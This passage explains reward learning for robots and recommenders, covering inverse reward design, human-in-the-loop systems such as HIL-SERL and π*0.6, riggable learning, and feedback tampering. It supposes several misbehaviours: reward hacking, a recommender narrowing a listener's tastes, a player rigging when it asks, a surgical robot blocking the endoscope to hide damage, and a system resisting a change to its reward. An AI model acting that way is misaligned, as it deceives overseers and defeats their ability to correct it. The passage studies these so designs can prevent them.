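|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |

Alice's reward has no term for lava, so a robot that took it literally would drive across the lava. A robot that maximised the average reward over the three possibilities would do the same, because the average value of lava is zero. Knowing the goal is uncertain is therefore not enough to make a robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long one.

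The experiments used small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when neither had a lava detector and each square was represented only by a list of 50 numbers. Both did worse when Alice's reward used a terrain classifier instead of the raw numbers. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which hurt the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer the goal from the classifier's terrain labels, which is harder than inferring it from the raw numbers.

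The method also reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function without doing what the designer intended. In one test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but some new squares matched the target on only one sensor. The cautious robot went to a target that matched on both.

A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. It would steer around a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention. The method also assumes that the rewards the robot considers include one close to the true reward, and the tests covered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

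A suturing reward that a programmer tested only on rubber is good evidence about where the needle should go in rubber, but it gives almost no evidence about what to do when a vessel bleeds. The household robot can usually avoid trouble by stopping, but stopping beside an open artery may be the worst thing a surgical robot can do, so a cautious one needs a surgeon who can take over at once.

### A separate reward for each environment

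If a written reward is only evidence about the goal, a designer need not write one that works everywhere. In the flat where the household robot's owner wanted it to take the middle route, any penalty between about 0.67 and 8 minutes per scuff leads to that route. Suppose that in another flat she prefers 15 minutes without a scuff to 11 minutes with one, which requires a penalty above 4. A designer might write 2 for the first flat and 6 for the second. These penalties conflict if they are treated as rules, but if each is treated as evidence of the route she wants in that flat, together they imply a penalty between 4 and 8.

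Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested whether people find it easier to write a separate reward function for each environment than one for all the environments together. They asked 30 people to set the weights of a reward function for five grid worlds, and 60 people to do it for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone used both methods. A program then combined the separate rewards with the formula from inverse reward design.

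On average across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design and reduced regret by 69.8%. Regret is how far the robot's behaviour in new environments fell short of the best possible. Participants also rated separate design much easier. It still did better when the researchers treated the joint reward as evidence too, so the benefit did not come only from the extra inference.

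Separate design helped most when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. People did better with it when each grid world had three or four of the five terrain types. The methods were about equal with two types, because the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, because each separate problem was as hard as the joint one. The time saved was no longer significant with three, seven or nine environments.

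Ratner and colleagues showed the participants the path the robot should take, so the participants only had to find weights that produced it. Real designers do not have this advantage. In surgery, somebody would first have to determine the right movement for each patient, and the method does not help with that.

### Two robot systems that combine human input

HIL-SERL and π\*0.6, the two robot systems that did well with human takeovers, also use demonstrations and success labels. People define the goal with the labels and use the demonstrations and takeovers to help the robot reach it. Neither system calculates probabilities for different goals.

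The researchers behind HIL-SERL, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the following procedure:

1. A person teleoperates the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes.
2. A program trains a classifier on these images to recognise success. The robot will later receive a positive reward only when the classifier detects a finished task.
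3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises, and the person takes over when it gets stuck. Each training batch draws half its examples from the demonstrations and takeovers and half from practice, which also includes the takeovers.

The researchers compared this with a version of DAgger that had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers but learned only by copying. They measured success rates across 100 attempts per task.

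| Task | Practice time | Copying | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt on pulleys | 6 h | 2% | 100% |

Since the amount of human help was similar, the difference comes mostly from the reward and from learning by practice. The robots also became faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for robots that learned by copying. Even a robot that succeeds in all of 100 attempts could have a true success rate of about 97%, which would be excellent for handling memory cards but alarmingly low for surgery on arteries.

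Luo and colleagues tested what the human help contributed by removing parts of it on three tasks. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel, but it always flipped an object in a pan, which happens so quickly that a person can hardly intervene. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most in long tasks where a robot can get stuck.

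In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence used the same ingredients on a much larger scale. Their vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the particular task. After that, it attempted the task itself, sometimes with an expert ready to take over, and people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

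Under a deliberately simple reward, the robot loses one point for every step and many more if the attempt fails. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later predicts 70, the robot has moved 30 steps closer to success in ten steps, so those actions have an advantage of +20. Training labels each action good if its advantage exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise, and the robot then acts as if asked for a good action.

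On the hardest tasks in Amin and colleagues' own tests, the practice more than doubled hourly output and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

In some experiments, the robot learned from the labels and its own practice, without takeovers. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised the rate of successful T-shirt folding by 50%. In another test, the robot often left the collar facing down. People labelled those attempts as failures, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Box assembly also used takeovers, in 360 of the 960 attempts per round, and the number of successes per hour fell before it doubled.

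Amin and colleagues mark every human takeover as good, regardless of the prediction model's output. They acknowledge that even experts vary in how well they take over and cannot correct subtle faults such as slowness. They say takeovers mainly fix large mistakes, while the robot improves the details through its own practice.

### How far to trust a correction

Several systems from 2026 keep this combination but use the corrections differently. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), robots learn from demonstrations until they succeed about 40% of the time, then practise with an operator who can overwrite individual movements. The paper reports that these corrections reduce how much the robots need to explore. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with supervised practice on five tasks.

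Physical Intelligence's successor, *RL Token* (2026), keeps the large model's proposed movement as a starting point and trains a separate policy to edit it. Training penalises large edits, so the robot departs from the proposal only where it predicts an improvement. *BEE* (2026) extends this idea by recording what the large model proposed when a person took over. A separate correction model learns the difference between that proposal and the person's action. *BEE* reports that its method had the highest success rates of those compared on three real tasks and one simulated task, and needed the fewest takeovers on the real tasks.

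Corrections are least reliable on humanoid robots, because a person has to control the whole body and the fingers at once. *ROVE* (2026) found that operators' takeovers were often hesitant or wrong, and that a robot that treats them as expert actions can learn the errors. *ROVE* therefore uses experience of mixed quality to learn which actions tend to lead to success, and judges the takeovers on that basis too. In terms of Jeon and colleagues' formula, *ROVE* does not give the person at the controls the very high $\beta$ that π\*0.6 does.

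*ROVE*'s approach works when success is easy to recognise. Success in surgery is often hard to recognise, so a robot would have no reliable way to judge the surgeon's takeovers.

### Recommendations that change tastes

In the cases so far, the goal existed before the system started to learn it. This may not be true for a music player, because the songs it plays can change what the listener likes.

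Suppose a listener enjoys varied music and finishes 60% of the songs a music player chooses for her. If the player switched to one simple style, she would finish only 50% in the first month, but her taste would narrow and she would finish 80% for the rest of the year. That averages 77.5% over the twelve months, so a player that maximised finished songs over a year would choose the simple style. A player that looked only one song ahead would keep the music varied, because she would be more likely to finish the next song. Planning over a longer period helped Spotify find podcasts that people return to, but it can also reward a system for changing people.

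In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers estimate such changes before they release a recommender. The designers train a model of users on past data, including how preferences respond to what people see, and use it to simulate the new recommender's effects. They then penalise the recommender for predicted changes outside a set they consider safe, such as those that would happen without its influence. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

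This assumes that past data reveals preferences as well as behaviour, and that the model can predict how people would respond to a recommender nobody has used yet. Somebody also has to decide which changes are safe. If a player introduces a listener to jazz and she learns to enjoy it, the player has changed her tastes, and she may be grateful. A baseline without influence is also hard to define for a streaming service, because it always has to put something on the screen.

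### Learning processes that a system can steer

A player can also influence what it learns about the listener, without changing her taste, by choosing when to ask her. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues analysed systems that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for different reward functions. They call the process riggable if the system's actions can change its expected result.

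Suppose the player can earn 10 points if it concludes that the listener wants calm songs, but only 6 if it concludes that she wants familiar ones, which are harder for it to find. If it asks in the afternoon, she is equally likely to give either answer, so it expects 8 points. If it asks at bedtime, she always answers "calm", but the interruption loses it a point. A player that assumes every answer is true expects 9 points at bedtime, so it asks then. This is a bad choice under both reward functions, because the interruption loses a point whichever kind of music she wants.

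Unriggability requires that the expected result be the same for every policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,P(R \mid h) \mid \pi\,] = \mathbb{E}\,[\,P(R \mid h) \mid \pi'\,]$$

Here $h$ is the history, $R$ is any of the possible reward functions, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are any two policies. The earlier Bayesian calculation meets this condition. Before the loud song, the probability of a skip was 0.45. A skip would raise the probability of "calm" to 0.78, and no skip would lower it to 0.27. The weighted average of these results is 0.5, the same as the starting estimate, so playing the song cannot, on average, shift the estimate towards the easier goal. Similarly, if the player's model included the fact that everyone says "calm" at bedtime, the answer would not change its estimate, and there would be no gain from asking then.

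Armstrong and colleagues also define a stronger condition, uninfluenceability. The right reward function has to depend on facts about the world that the system can discover but not create:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Each $\mu$ is a possible environment, including the person in it. The history changes only the probabilities of the environments, not the link from environment to reward. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

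Designers must supply that fixed link, $P(R \mid \mu)$, in advance. For the listener, they would have to specify which facts about her determine what she really wants, which is much of the original problem.

### Interfering with the feedback

In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues published work on a related danger they call feedback tampering. Suppose a surgical robot loses a point whenever the surgeon takes over. It could avoid takeovers by operating well, or by keeping an instrument between the endoscope and the tissue so that the surgeon doesn't see the damage it causes. If the robot also learns its reward from her takeovers, it would learn to treat that damage as acceptable.

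Everitt and colleagues analyse designs that remove the incentive to tamper:

| Design | Why tampering stops paying | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every plan by the current reward model | Changing a later reward model gains nothing under the current one | The current model is good enough to act on |
| Treat feedback as evidence about a fixed goal | Feedback that the system caused itself is not evidence about the goal | An accurate model of how people give feedback, even when someone manipulates them |
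| Use the feedback the person would have given under a fixed default policy | The system's real actions cannot affect that imagined feedback | An accurate prediction of that feedback, and a default policy that makes it informative |

A system that judges plans by its current model may try to prevent a change it foresees in its reward, because the new reward would lead it away from its current goal. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the system plan as if its current reward function will never change. It then has no reason to resist a correction, but it may prepare poorly for one.

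HIL-SERL comes close to this design, since people train its success classifier before the robot starts to practise. The robot's behaviour therefore cannot affect the classifier's training, but the robot may still find a position that the classifier wrongly labels as success. Everitt and colleagues treat giving a reward function misleading inputs as a separate problem, and none of the designs in the table solves it.

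The second and third designs need a good causal model of the person. To learn correctly when the surgeon does not take over, the robot would have to know whether she could see the tissue and was paying attention. A hospital can make this easier by giving her a camera that the robot's instruments cannot block, and by having someone other than the robot decide which recordings she reviews.
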